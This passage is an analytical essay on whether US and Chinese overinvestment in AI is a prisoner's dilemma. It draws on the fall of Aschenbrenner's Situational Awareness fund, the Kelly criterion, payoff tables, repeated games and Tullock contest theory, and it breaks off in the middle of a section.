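# The prisoner's dilemma over how much the United States and China stake on AI

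## The argument and the rule for sizing a bet

Firms in the United States and China are putting very large sums into artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for data centres, chips and the power supply to run them. Much of the American money is borrowed. If AI earns less than its backers expect, or earns it too late to repay the loans, the losses will spread beyond those firms to banks, pension funds and public finances. Critics tend to blame poor judgement for the size of the bet, but in August 2026 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attributed it to rivalry. He argued that two rivals who each believe the winner of a race takes most of the gains will both overinvest, because each does better by betting heavily whatever the other does. Both would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

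Which explanation is right matters in practice, because good advice can correct a mistake but does much less to change an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the players may understand the advice and still lose by following it.

A country's stake is the resources its firms, lenders and government commit to AI and would lose if the bet failed. A country is all-in when its stake is so large that losing it, or earning returns too late, would cause a financial crisis. A stake is prudent if the country could absorb its loss.

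### The collapse of Situational Awareness

The exchange that produced Goertzel's argument began with a hedge fund. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), published a 165-page essay. He argued that governments, businesses and investors were underestimating how quickly AI would transform the economy, according to Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*. That year he started a fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on the same thesis. He bought shares in suppliers of the AI build-out, such as the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and took a private stake in the AI company Anthropic. The Free Press reported that he also bet against software companies that he expected AI to displace. He invested with borrowed money, which The Wall Street Journal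 put at three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

This worked very well at first. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times figure cited in The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Then AI shares fell. An index of 30 chip stocks lost more than 20% in July (Morrow and Towfighi 2026, *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*), and most of Aschenbrenner's favourites did worse. His banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral because the assets behind his loans had lost value. He sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed prices down and led to more calls. Traders who had worked out what he owned bet on further falls. On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought the bulk of his public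 portfolio at more than 10% below its market value. The fund lost 67% that month, according to his letter to investors, cited by Sen and Saini (2026).

The published figures for the fund's size are not consistent. Roytburg gives $45 billion in capital at the peak and $10 billion after the sale. Business Standard's *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund* gives about $30 billion at the start of July and about $8 billion at the end. A 67% loss would reduce $30 billion to $10 billion, but $45 billion only to $15 billion, so the larger number may include assets bought with loans. Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* describes it as portfolio value. The leverage figure should also be treated with some caution. With four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, a 25% fall wipes out the capital, and many of the fund's shares fell further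 than that. Presumably the fund used borrowing for only part of its holdings, or reduced it as prices fell.

He was not ruined, either. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter and was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* works through the compounding: £100 became £539 by the end of June and about £189 three months later. (An investor who arrived on 1 July with £100 had £35.)

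The collapse did not refute his view of AI either. The build-out he predicted is happening, as The Decoder points out, and some of the shares rebounded right after he had to sell. According to the trading newsletter Moontower, the trouble with borrowing is that a borrower has to be right about the timing and the path of prices as well as where they end up. A country that owes money on its data centres has a similar problem, though its lenders do not revalue the collateral every day.

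In November am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* quoted the rule Aschenbrenner had since set himself: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." That is close to a definition of a prudent stake. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reported that he had by then rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options. Aschenbrenner could decide for himself how much to risk, but Goertzel contends that a country in a race cannot.

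### Marcus's reading and Goertzel's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, treated the fund as a picture of the whole American economy in a blog post called "Leopold's Folly". The details here come from Goertzel's summary of that post. Marcus opens with cheque-kiting, a fraud in which someone writes cheques between accounts at different banks and exploits the clearing delay, so that each account looks funded by cheques drawn on the others. He claims that AI companies' deals have a similar dynamic, though he does not accuse the companies of the crime. In his account, chipmakers invest in AI laboratories, which buy chips through cloud providers that the chipmakers also back. Ordinary bridge financing also involves spending now against income that will arrive later, and an observer can tell the two apart only afterwards, by whether the deposit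 came in time.

Marcus then turns to the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. He draws on the investor Bill Gurley's post-mortem of the fund and says that the United States has gone "Full Kelly" on generative AI, with companies, investors and increasingly the government all borrowing to back one correlated bet. Goertzel repeats the essay's figure that 87.5% of recent venture capital went into AI. In another post on his blog, Marcus wrote that he still expected the whole thing to collapse eventually.

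Two of the fund's bankers drew milder lessons from its fall. Realtid's *Två storbankschefer varnar* reported that Brian Moynihan of Bank of America called the turbulence a warning sign for markets that run on high valuations and borrowed money. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan worried about hidden leverage but would not call the situation systemically dangerous, and thought the market had shown resilience by absorbing the fund's fall. It may have, but it absorbed one fund because another had the cash to buy, which does not show that an economy that has mostly made the same bet would be resilient. The state would then be the buyer of last resort. Goertzel points out that lenders cannot issue a margin call to the American government, though the government can end up paying through inflation.

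Goertzel accepts most of the financial diagnosis. He agrees that the bet is too big, and he thinks this holds whatever one believes about AI. Even someone certain that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive in 2029 should not want a whole financial system to depend on the month it arrives. He disagrees with Marcus about what a crash would prove. He reads Marcus as treating financial fragility as a reason for pessimism about the technology, and he considers these nearly independent questions.

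To show this, Goertzel runs three scenarios against one schedule of debts, with the main refinancing due between 2028 and 2030. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, revenue roughly keeps pace with what the industry owes after a couple of tight years. If it arrives in 2035, the industry can cover its debts in the long run but falls about $1.8 trillion short in 2028–2030, when it has to pay. In the third scenario, AI levels off as merely a large industry. He expects a financial crisis to be the most likely outcome in all three. He describes the modelling as a mix of intuition and simple quantities, so the $1.8 trillion figure is too rough to rely on. The 2035 scenario is still useful because it shows how a country can be right about AI and all-in at once, if the revenue arrives after the debts are due.

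Marcus and Goertzel also disagree about the cause. Marcus describes a country that has forgotten to diversify. Goertzel replies that each firm sizes its own bet more or less sensibly, but nobody manages the total, and a race between two states then keeps it too high. If both sides see the race as winner-take-most (the leader gets most of the gains), a country that trims its stake while its rival does not will "survive the financial draw and lose the strategic one". Both countries would be better off if both held back, but they end up staking too much. On this view, Marcus's advice is correct, but the people he is advising are not free to take it.

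Goertzel traces the idea of AI as a matter of national survival in large part to Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. He enjoys the irony that Aschenbrenner, whose fund became the emblem of overbetting, had also helped to make the case for it. Goertzel discloses an interest of his own. He builds decentralised AI systems, and his own essay ends by proposing them as a way out.

### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956. It applies to a gambler who can make a favourable bet repeatedly and must decide what share of his money to stake each time. He wastes his advantage if he stakes too little, but if he stakes everything, he is left with nothing the first time he loses. The Kelly fraction is the share between these that makes his wealth grow fastest in the long run.

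Suppose the gambler wins with probability p, and that a win pays b dollars for each dollar staked. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because gains and losses multiply, the natural measure of growth is the average logarithm of these factors:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Over many rounds the share of wins settles near p, and the gambler's actual growth rate settles near g(f). Setting the derivative to zero gives the f at which g is highest:

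f* = p − (1 − p)/b

For an even-money bet (b = 1) with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. The table shows the growth rate for this and other stakes, and the median result after 100 rounds for a gambler who starts with $1.

| Share staked each round | Average log growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | $4.50 |
| 20% (full Kelly) | 2.0% | $7.49 |
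| 25% | 1.9% | $6.56 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $4.37 |
| 39% | about 0 | $0.99 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $0.03 |
| 100% | ruin at the first loss | $0 |

Many professionals stake half the Kelly fraction because it keeps about three quarters of the growth with much smaller swings. A gambler who stakes the full fraction has a 50% chance of losing half his money at some point, and a one in three chance of halving it before he doubles it, according to Moontower, which draws on the book *Fortune's Formula*. People also find the rule hard to follow. In coin-flipping studies by Victor Haghani, a former partner in the failed fund Long-Term Capital Management, finance professionals with a 60/40 coin in their favour went broke by betting far more than the rule prescribes.

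The table also shows that much of the talk about the fund uses the term wrongly. In the example, full Kelly means staking only 20% of the money in each round, which is far from all-in. Yet The Free Press tells its readers that on Wall Street "going full Kelly" means aiming for the maximum possible return with no regard for the risk of loss, and the investor Cliff Asness joked to the same outlet that "You never go full Kelly". Goertzel keeps closer to the original meaning but is wrong that going even a little beyond full Kelly guarantees eventual ruin for anyone who keeps doing it. If a gambler stakes 25% instead of 20%, their money grows slightly more slowly, and growth turns negative only near 39%. Beyond that point wealth dwindles towards nothing, and a single loss can wipe out a player who stakes everything or has borrowed to stake more. Neither Marcus's warning nor Goertzel's reply depends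 on ruin being guaranteed just beyond full Kelly. Both are about a country that is all-in, and "all-in" is the better term for that.

Aschenbrenner may not have bet more than the Kelly rule recommends, given his own forecasts. For shares, the Kelly fraction is roughly the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the variance (the square of the volatility), and it can exceed 100%. Moontower quotes an estimate by the fund manager Richard Craib that Situational Awareness had a volatility of about 150% a year. If that came from fourfold leverage, the underlying portfolio had a volatility of about 37.5%, and fourfold leverage was the full Kelly bet for anyone who expected that portfolio to beat its borrowing costs by about 56% a year. That is a wild forecast, but a manager with his recent record could have believed it, and the formula does not correct for overconfidence.

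### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the odds are known, and a small error in them can matter a great deal. Suppose the true chance of winning in the example is 55%, not 60%. The Kelly fraction is then 10%, and a gambler who keeps staking 20% has a growth rate of almost exactly zero. For AI, nobody knows the odds to within five percentage points, or probably even to within thirty. That is a reason to stake less than one's best guess implies, and it is the strongest argument Marcus can take from Kelly.

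The rule also assumes that there are many separate rounds and that the gambler wants what the rule maximises. The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the second assumption in the 1970s. He accepted that, given enough rounds, the Kelly gambler will almost certainly be ahead of anyone who stakes some other fixed fraction. But he denied that everyone should therefore bet this way, because "almost certainly ahead" leaves out how much money is at stake in the rare cases when the Kelly gambler is behind. Someone who stakes everything on the 60% coin for 100 rounds has an expected wealth of about $83 million for each dollar. All of it comes from the one sequence in which he never loses, which has a chance of less than one in 10²². A person who cared only about expected money should take that gamble. Hardly anyone would, but their reason comes from what they want, not from a theorem about the long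 run.

People with less extreme attitudes to risk should choose less extreme stakes. In standard utility theory, the Kelly fraction is exactly right for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. A bolder person, whose utility rises with the square root of wealth, should stake about 38% on the same coin, even though his typical wealth would then barely grow. A more cautious person, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, should stake about 10%. If each round uses a fresh, independent coin, these fractions are the same for one round as for a thousand. The formula can therefore still be useful for a single bet, but its justification then rests on preferences, which can differ among citizens of one country, rather than on long-run growth.

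A national bet on AI fits the Kelly rule awkwardly. It looks like repeated play, because firms decide each year how many more data centres to build. But these instalments mostly pay off or fail together, depending on whether AI revenue arrives in time. A hundred of them are closer to one big coin toss than to a hundred small ones, so the averaging that Kelly relies on has little effect. Still, a country that comes through the AI bet will have other things to invest in for as long as it exists, so it has the same reason as a repeat gambler to avoid ruin, even if it makes this bet only once.

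The most important difference between Kelly's gambler and a country in the AI race is that the country has a rival. The gambler plays against fixed odds, so his stake does not change his chance of winning, and the money he keeps back holds its value. In a race, a larger stake may well improve the chance of winning, and a rival's lead could reduce the value of the money a country kept safe. Marcus may be right that the United States is overbetting by any gambler's standard, but deciding whether it should bet less requires a theory that includes the rival.

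### The game and its four claims

Game theory does this by letting the result for each player depend on what both choose. A dominant strategy is better for a player than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, but when both follow it, they get a result that both like less than mutual restraint. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whether or not his partner talks, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

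In Goertzel's version, two countries each choose between a prudent stake and going all-in. He says that prudence is dominated and that mutual excess is the Nash equilibrium. The first claim is stronger, because mutual excess could be an equilibrium even if each country would prefer to hold back once the other did. He argues that a country that holds back while its rival goes all-in loses the race, but he says much less about what happens when the rival holds back. In that case, a country might win with a moderate stake and avoid the crisis, and if it would prefer to do that, going all-in is not dominant.

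Taken apart, the argument comes to four claims, and evidence can count against each of them separately.

1. The gains from AI are winner-take-most, or the two governments believe that they are. The belief alone could drive a race. Whether the race is worth winning depends on the facts.
2. Going all-in is the dominant strategy. This fails if a country would do better with a smaller stake against either kind of rival, the restrained or the unrestrained.
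3. Both countries are all-in. Enormous spending does not establish this, because a rich country can lose an enormous sum and carry on. The test is whether the loss, or a long delay in getting paid, would bring on a financial crisis in the United States and in China.
4. Nobody who could reduce the stake is free to follow advice to do so. Firms, lenders or governments that cut back while the race was on, and did not suffer for it, would be evidence against this, and so would a workable agreement between the two countries to hold back together.

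## When all-in is the better choice whatever the rival does

Whether going all-in is a dominant strategy depends on only a few quantities, and a small example shows which. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 more to a country than losing it. That figure includes any harm the country expects to suffer by coming second, so it would be larger for a government that dreads losing. If both countries stake the same amount, each wins half the time. If one goes all-in and the other stays prudent, the all-in country wins 90% of the time. Going all-in also carries a 30% chance of a financial crisis in which the country loses 80, an expected loss of 24. A prudent stake carries no such risk.

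In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China prudent | China all-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States prudent | 50, 50 | 10, 66 |
| United States all-in | 66, 10 | 26, 26 |

If both countries are prudent, each expects half of 100, or 50. If both go all-in, each still expects 50 from the race but loses 24 to the risk of a crisis, which leaves 26. If only one goes all-in, it expects 90 − 24 = 66 and its rival expects 10.

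If China is prudent, the United States gets 50 by being prudent too and 66 by going all-in. If China goes all-in, the United States gets 10 by being prudent and 26 by going all-in. All-in is better by 16 in both cases, so it is dominant. China faces the same payoffs, so both go all-in and get 26 each, though each would have gotten 50 if both had been prudent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects alone, R (reward) to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (sucker) to a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The payoffs here meet that condition, since 66 > 50 > 26 > 10.

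Each country can reach this result knowing only its own payoffs, so an American planner does not have to guess what China intends. Even a perfectly verified Chinese promise of restraint would not help, because the United States would respond by going all-in for a payoff of 66. If this is the real game, mistrust does not cause the problem and better information will not solve it.

### The condition for dominance

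Call the prize V, the all-in country's chance of beating a prudent rival e, the chance of a crisis q and the cost of a crisis C. Against a prudent rival, going all-in raises the chance of winning from ½ to e. Against an all-in rival, it raises the chance from 1 − e to ½. Both are increases of e − ½, so all-in is dominant when

(e − ½)V > qC

Going all-in is the better choice whatever the rival does if the gain in the chance of winning, times the prize, exceeds the expected loss from a crisis, qC. In the example, the two values are 40 and 24. Mutual restraint is better for both countries whenever qC is above zero, because two all-in countries have the same even chance of winning as two prudent ones but also risk a crisis. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever qC is above zero but less than the gain in the chance of winning times the prize.

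All-in remains dominant under fairly large changes to any one number. If the numbers are changed one at a time, the all-in country's chance of beating a prudent one has to stay above 74%, the chance of a crisis below 50%, the loss from a crisis below 133, and the value of the prize above 60.

Goertzel expects a crisis to be the most likely outcome however fast AI develops. If he means a chance above 50%, all-in is no longer dominant with the other numbers used here. But if the prize is worth more than two and a half times the loss from the crisis, a 90% chance of beating a prudent rival makes all-in dominant even when the crisis is certain. Someone who thinks AGI will decide which country leads the world for a century would easily believe the prize is that large. However, the size of the prize is probably the least certain number in the example, and a large enough guess can justify almost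 any stake.

The payoffs are also averages, and they must reflect how much a country minds each outcome. A country as averse to ruin as Kelly's gambler should set the loss from a crisis higher than the money it would lose. If that loss exceeds 133, prudence becomes dominant. A government that also sees losing the race as ruin will set the prize higher too, so aversion to risk does not by itself favour either choice.

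### How small changes produce other games

Suppose that an all-in country beats a prudent one only 70% of the time, perhaps because the follower can copy much of what the leader does. The all-in country then gets 46 and the prudent one 30. Going all-in raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20, but it brings an expected loss of 24. Prudence is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and it also leads to the result that both countries prefer. A country that went all-in in this case would be making the mistake Marcus describes, and advice could correct it.

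In the example so far, either all-in or prudence must be dominant, because the gain from going all-in is the same whether the rival goes all-in or holds back. The best choice can depend on the rival only if there is some extra effect when both race or when both hold back.

| Assumption changed | Both prudent | All-in against prudent | Prudent against all-in | Both all-in | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
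| None | 50 | 66 | 10 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All-in beats prudent 70% of the time | 50 | 46 | 30 | 26 | Prudence dominant |
| Extra cost of 20 to each if both race | 50 | 66 | 10 | 6 | Chicken |
| Extra gain of 20 to each if both hold back | 70 | 66 | 10 | 26 | Stag hunt |

Racing might do extra damage when both countries do it, because two crises at once would leave no healthy economy to buy the failing assets. If this lowers each country's payoff by another 20, two all-in countries get 6 each. A country still does better by racing if its rival holds back (66 against 50), but it now does better by holding back if its rival races (10 against 6). This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. As W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out, its order of preferences differs from that of the prisoner's dilemma only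 in the last two places. This difference is enough to leave neither player with a dominant strategy.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one country races and the other gives way. Each country wants to be the one that races, so each benefits from looking committed to racing. If China believes that the United States will never cut its stake, China's best reply is to cut its own. In a third equilibrium, neither country knows what the other will do, and each races with a probability of 80%. Both then race 64% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 18.

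The extra cost can make holding back the better choice only if holding back avoids it. Suppose an American crisis damages China through trade and financial markets however much China has staked, and a Chinese crisis does the same to the United States. Both countries are then worse off because of their rival's gamble, but neither can reduce that loss by holding back, so all-in remains dominant.

Joint restraint might also bring a gain that neither country can get alone, such as freer trade in chips. If that gain is worth an extra 20 to each, mutual restraint is worth 70 to each. Restraint then becomes the better reply to restraint (70 against 66), but racing is still the better reply to racing (26 against 10). This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can give up and catch a hare alone.

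In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so neither country wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep. With these numbers, though, holding back is the better choice only for a country that is more than 80% sure its rival will hold back too, because it loses 16 if its trust is misplaced and gains only 4 if it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for a player with no idea what the other will do: racing is better if T + P exceeds R + S. Here T + P is 92 and R + S is 80, so two countries that would both prefer mutual restraint could easily end up racing. The extra gain must exceed 16 to create a stag hunt, and 32 for restraint to pass this test.

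Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the same kind of reasoning about states that arm against each other. He argued that cooperation is more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other, loses little by being exploited, gains a lot from mutual cooperation, loses a lot from mutual non-cooperation, and expects the other to cooperate. The changes in the table move the payoffs in the directions he describes. Expectations make no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, confidence that the rival will hold back is a reason to do the same, but in chicken it is a reason to race. An American official who reassures China that the United States will show restraint could therefore make China more likely to hold back or more likely to race, depending on the game.

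Another possibility is that racing is good for both countries. If two all-in countries each gained an extra 30 because useful AI arrived sooner, they would get 56 each, more than the 50 from mutual prudence. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, and only the risk that builds up over the rounds makes the game as a whole a dilemma. In a deadlock, the countries would also ignore Marcus's advice, but they would have no reason to regret it.

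Writers disagree about which game fits the real race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, presents the prisoner's dilemma as the view of those who favour racing, then argues against that view.

### When a crisis also loses the race

In Goertzel's phrase about surviving the financial draw and losing the strategic one, as in the table, the two draws are independent. An all-in country that suffers a crisis loses 80 but is as likely to win the race as before. That seems doubtful, because a financial crisis cuts off new lending, and a country that can no longer pay for chips and power may have to stop building while its rival continues.

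Suppose that a country in crisis loses to one that is not, and that two countries in crisis are evenly matched again. A country that goes all-in alone now has a 70% chance of avoiding a crisis and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning. It therefore wins 63% of the time and gets 63 − 24 = 39. Its prudent rival wins the other 37%, mostly because the all-in country has had a crisis. Two prudent countries still get 50 each, and two all-in countries still get 26 each.

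| | China prudent | China all-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States prudent | 50, 50 | 37, 39 |
| United States all-in | 39, 37 | 26, 26 |

Prudence is now the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 50, against 39 for going all-in, when the rival is prudent, and 37 against 26 when the rival is all-in. The prize, the chance and cost of a crisis, and the 90% chance that an all-in country beats a prudent one if it stays solvent are all unchanged. The dilemma disappears because the prudent country is still solvent after its rival's crisis.

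The condition for all-in to be dominant becomes

((1 − q)e − ½)V > qC

With the other numbers unchanged, this holds only while the chance of a crisis is below about 24%, down from the earlier limit of 50%. Even a government that cared only about winning should stay prudent if the chance of a crisis is above about 44%, because going all-in would then lower its chance of winning.

A crisis would probably not make a country lose the race every time. In the example, all-in stops being dominant once a crisis makes the country lose more than about 59% of the time. Goertzel gives reasons to think the true figure is higher and reasons to think it is lower. He writes that cutting debt in the middle of the race amounts to conceding it, and a financial crisis forces borrowers to cut debt. But he also expects the American government to step in because AI is "too strategic to fail", which would keep the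 country in the race at the public's expense. He adds that if data centre owners went bankrupt, new owners could buy the chips cheaply, and he thinks a crash might even speed up research by making computing power affordable for new approaches. His case for all-in therefore seems to hold only if the crisis is bad enough to make both countries wish they had held back but not bad enough to decide the race.

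The two countries might also fail in different ways. In Goertzel's account, the American build-out is funded by private debt and would fail suddenly, through margin calls and forced sales, while the Chinese one would fail slowly, with state banks absorbing the losses. To see how much this could matter, suppose a crisis takes the United States out of the race but leaves China in it, at the same financial cost.

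| | China prudent | China all-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States prudent | 50, 50 | 10, 66 |
| United States all-in | 39, 37 | 11, 41 |

All-in is the dominant strategy for China, which gets 66 rather than 50 against a prudent United States and 41 rather than 37 against an all-in one. The United States has no dominant strategy. It would rather hold back if China did, but it can work out that China will go all-in, and then all-in is better for the United States too, by 11 to 10. Both countries end up worse off than if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the player without a dominant strategy has to know the other's preferences. The American margin is only one point, and it vanishes if the chance of a crisis rises from 30% to 31%. Still, the example shows that both countries may race even if all-in is dominant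 for only one of them.

### The length of the race

The 30% chance of a crisis covers the whole race, so it ought to depend on how long the race lasts. Suppose an all-in country has a 10% chance of a crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then 19% over two years, 27% over three, and 52% over seven. If a crisis makes a country lose the race, all-in is dominant in a two-year race but not in a three-year one. If a crisis has no effect on the race, all-in is dominant in races of up to six years.

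Goertzel's scenarios depend on this kind of timing. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, he writes, the returns would come before the debt was due, and the borrowing would look too conservative in hindsight. If it arrives in 2035, an all-in country has to get through the refinancing of 2028–2030 before it can win anything. A government that believes the race is nearly over therefore has more reason to go all-in than one that expects it to last ten years, even if they agree about everything else.

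The 60% coin from the Kelly example shows the effect of length more clearly. Two gamblers compete to be the richer. The Kelly gambler stakes 20% of his money on each toss and the other stakes everything. After one toss, the all-in gambler is ahead with a probability of 60%. He is ahead after two tosses only if he wins both, which has a probability of 36%, and after five tosses the probability is below 8%. The all-in strategy is therefore likely to win only a very short race. The mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that the Kelly gambler's long-run lead holds against any essentially different strategy, as *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) recounts. The Kelly gambler also reaches a distant wealth target soonest on average.

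*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) shows that in a wide variety of contests between investors, the Kelly portfolio is the best choice against a rival in a single round as well as over many. The result assumes that investors may also take a fair gamble with their starting money. Without that gamble, the all-in gambler is the favourite on the first toss. If the Kelly gambler first swaps his dollar for a random sum between zero and two dollars, his chance of finishing the toss ahead rises from 40% to 50%, even though he still doesn't stake everything on the coin.

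This favours prudence only where wealth decides the contest, so that money a player has kept back counts towards winning. In Goertzel's race, what a country has kept counts for little once its rival has AGI. Even in contests over wealth, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) found that Kelly is optimal for investors who care about their relative wealth only under certain conditions, and that how far they should depart from it depends on their relative wealth at the start. A prudent country also cannot count on pulling ahead in time. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the Kelly strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead when the bets are risky, as in many business ventures. National bets on AI look much more like such ventures than like card games in which the player has a slight advantage.

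### Repeated play

The games so far are played once. But firms and governments set their AI budgets repeatedly, and each country can see some of what the other has done. Suppose the two countries play the game in the first table every round, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. If δ is 0.4, a payoff of 100 next round is worth 40 now. The weight δ is lower if a player is impatient or if the race may end before the next round.

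Each country could adopt a simple rule: hold back until the other goes all-in, then go all-in for ever. Game theorists call it the grim strategy. John Nash described it in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft report by Merrill Flood, who had devised the prisoner's dilemma with Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation. A country that breaks the restraint gets 66 instead of 50, a gain of 16. From the next round on it gets 26 instead of 50, a loss of 24 every time. Restraint holds if the gain is no larger than the value of those losses:

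16 ≤ 24δ/(1 − δ)

This gives δ ≥ 0.4. Tit for tat, a gentler strategy that begins by holding back and then copies the rival's last move, has the same threshold here.

A weight of 0.4 is a low requirement. A country that discounts the next round by 10% meets it if there is at least a 45% chance that the race will still be open. Two self-interested countries can therefore hold back indefinitely, without trusting each other or having anyone to enforce an agreement, even when all-in is dominant in every single round. The first table alone does not rule out restraint.

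Repetition makes restraint possible but is no reason to expect it. If each country believes the other will always race, racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient both are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result known as the folk theorem shows that there are equilibria with every degree of cooperation between constant racing and full restraint.

Punishment also has to come quickly. If a country can go all-in for two rounds before its rival notices, it collects the extra 16 twice, and restraint then requires a weight of about 0.63. If both countries know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in any round. Neither can be punished after the last round, so both race in it. Since both will race in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.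 Economists have found exceptions. For instance, if a player thinks the other might be following tit for tat, the two can cooperate until shortly before the end. But if Washington and Beijing agreed that the race would finish in 2029, restraint would be harder to sustain than if neither knew when it would end.

The most serious difficulty is that the grim strategy depends on retaliation, and a country that has decisively lost the race may be unable to retaliate. Suppose that a country going all-in alone has a probability d of gaining so large a lead that its rival can never punish it, and that it then collects 66 in every later round. The weight it must place on the future for restraint to be worthwhile rises from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 − d). The required weight is 0.5 if the chance of a decisive win is 20% and 0.8 if it is 50%. If the chance is above 60%, restraint is not worthwhile however patient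 the country is.

Patience can then make things worse, because a patient country puts more value on a permanent lead. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) makes this argument about war. Two states may have good short-run reasons to settle, but if doing better today means doing better tomorrow, a settlement gives up the chance of a lasting advantage. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) has a similar finding in a model with no final round. Adversaries who cannot enforce long-term contracts over arms may fail to keep even short-term ones that would benefit both, because each is trying to gain supremacy later.

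Whether the two countries hold back therefore depends a good deal on what a lead in AI is worth once one of them has it. If the follower can catch up within a few years, the countries are in a repeated game, and each can punish the other for going all-in. If the lead is permanent, only one round may matter.

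## How much rivals spend when the stake can vary

In the two-by-two game, a country is either prudent or all-in, but real countries can stake any amount in between. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies this kind of choice in competitions where every player pays its stake whether or not it wins.

Goertzel concludes from it that two evenly matched rivals who each believe they can win will together spend an amount "approaching the entire value" of the prize. Economists call contestants' total spending as a share of the prize "rent dissipation", so he is claiming that rent dissipation in the AI race is close to 100%. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* attributes the idea that spending equals the prize to the legal scholar Richard Posner. By the end of the 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock's work had offered a competing idea.

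### Tullock's contest

In Tullock's basic model, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth 100, a country that stakes x against a rival's y can expect a gain of

100x/(x + y) − x

The stake that maximizes this is 10√y − y, adapted from the formula that Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives for a prize of 1.

| Rival's stake | Best reply | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
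|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When two equal rivals each stake 25, neither can do better by changing its own stake, and this is the only pair of stakes for which that is true. Together they spend 50, which is half the prize and well below Goertzel's figure.

No stake is dominant in Tullock's contest, because the best reply depends on what the rival stakes. The best reply rises until the rival stakes 25 and then falls, since each extra dollar adds little to the chance of winning against a very heavy spender. A country facing a rival that stakes 64 does best to stake only 16. Any stake above 25 is dominated, because a stake of 25 does better whatever the rival spends. Goertzel's account differs in treating prudence as the dominated choice.

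A country can make its rival back off by publicly committing to a huge stake, but it gains less than it could with a smaller one. If it commits to 64 and the rival cuts its stake to 16, it wins 80% of the time, but its expected gain is only 80 − 64 = 16, compared with 25 if it had staked 25. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that with two players, Tullock's contest has the same outcome whether they move in turn or at once.

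Both countries could still be all-in when their combined stakes equal half the prize, because being all-in depends on how much a country can safely lose, not on what the prize is worth. Suppose neither country can safely lose more than 15. Against a rival that stakes 25, a country expects 22.5 if it stakes 15 and 25 if it stakes 25. Exceeding its safe limit therefore gains it only 2.5, and about the same if the rival stakes 15. If a crisis would lose the country 80, as assumed earlier, a crisis probability just above 3% is enough to make staying at the limit the better choice. A country seems to give up much more through restraint when it can choose only between a prudent stake and one that wins 90% of the time.

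### How steep the contest is

Luck matters a good deal in Tullock's basic contest, where a country that spends twice as much as its rival still loses one time in three. In an all-pay auction, the higher stake always wins.

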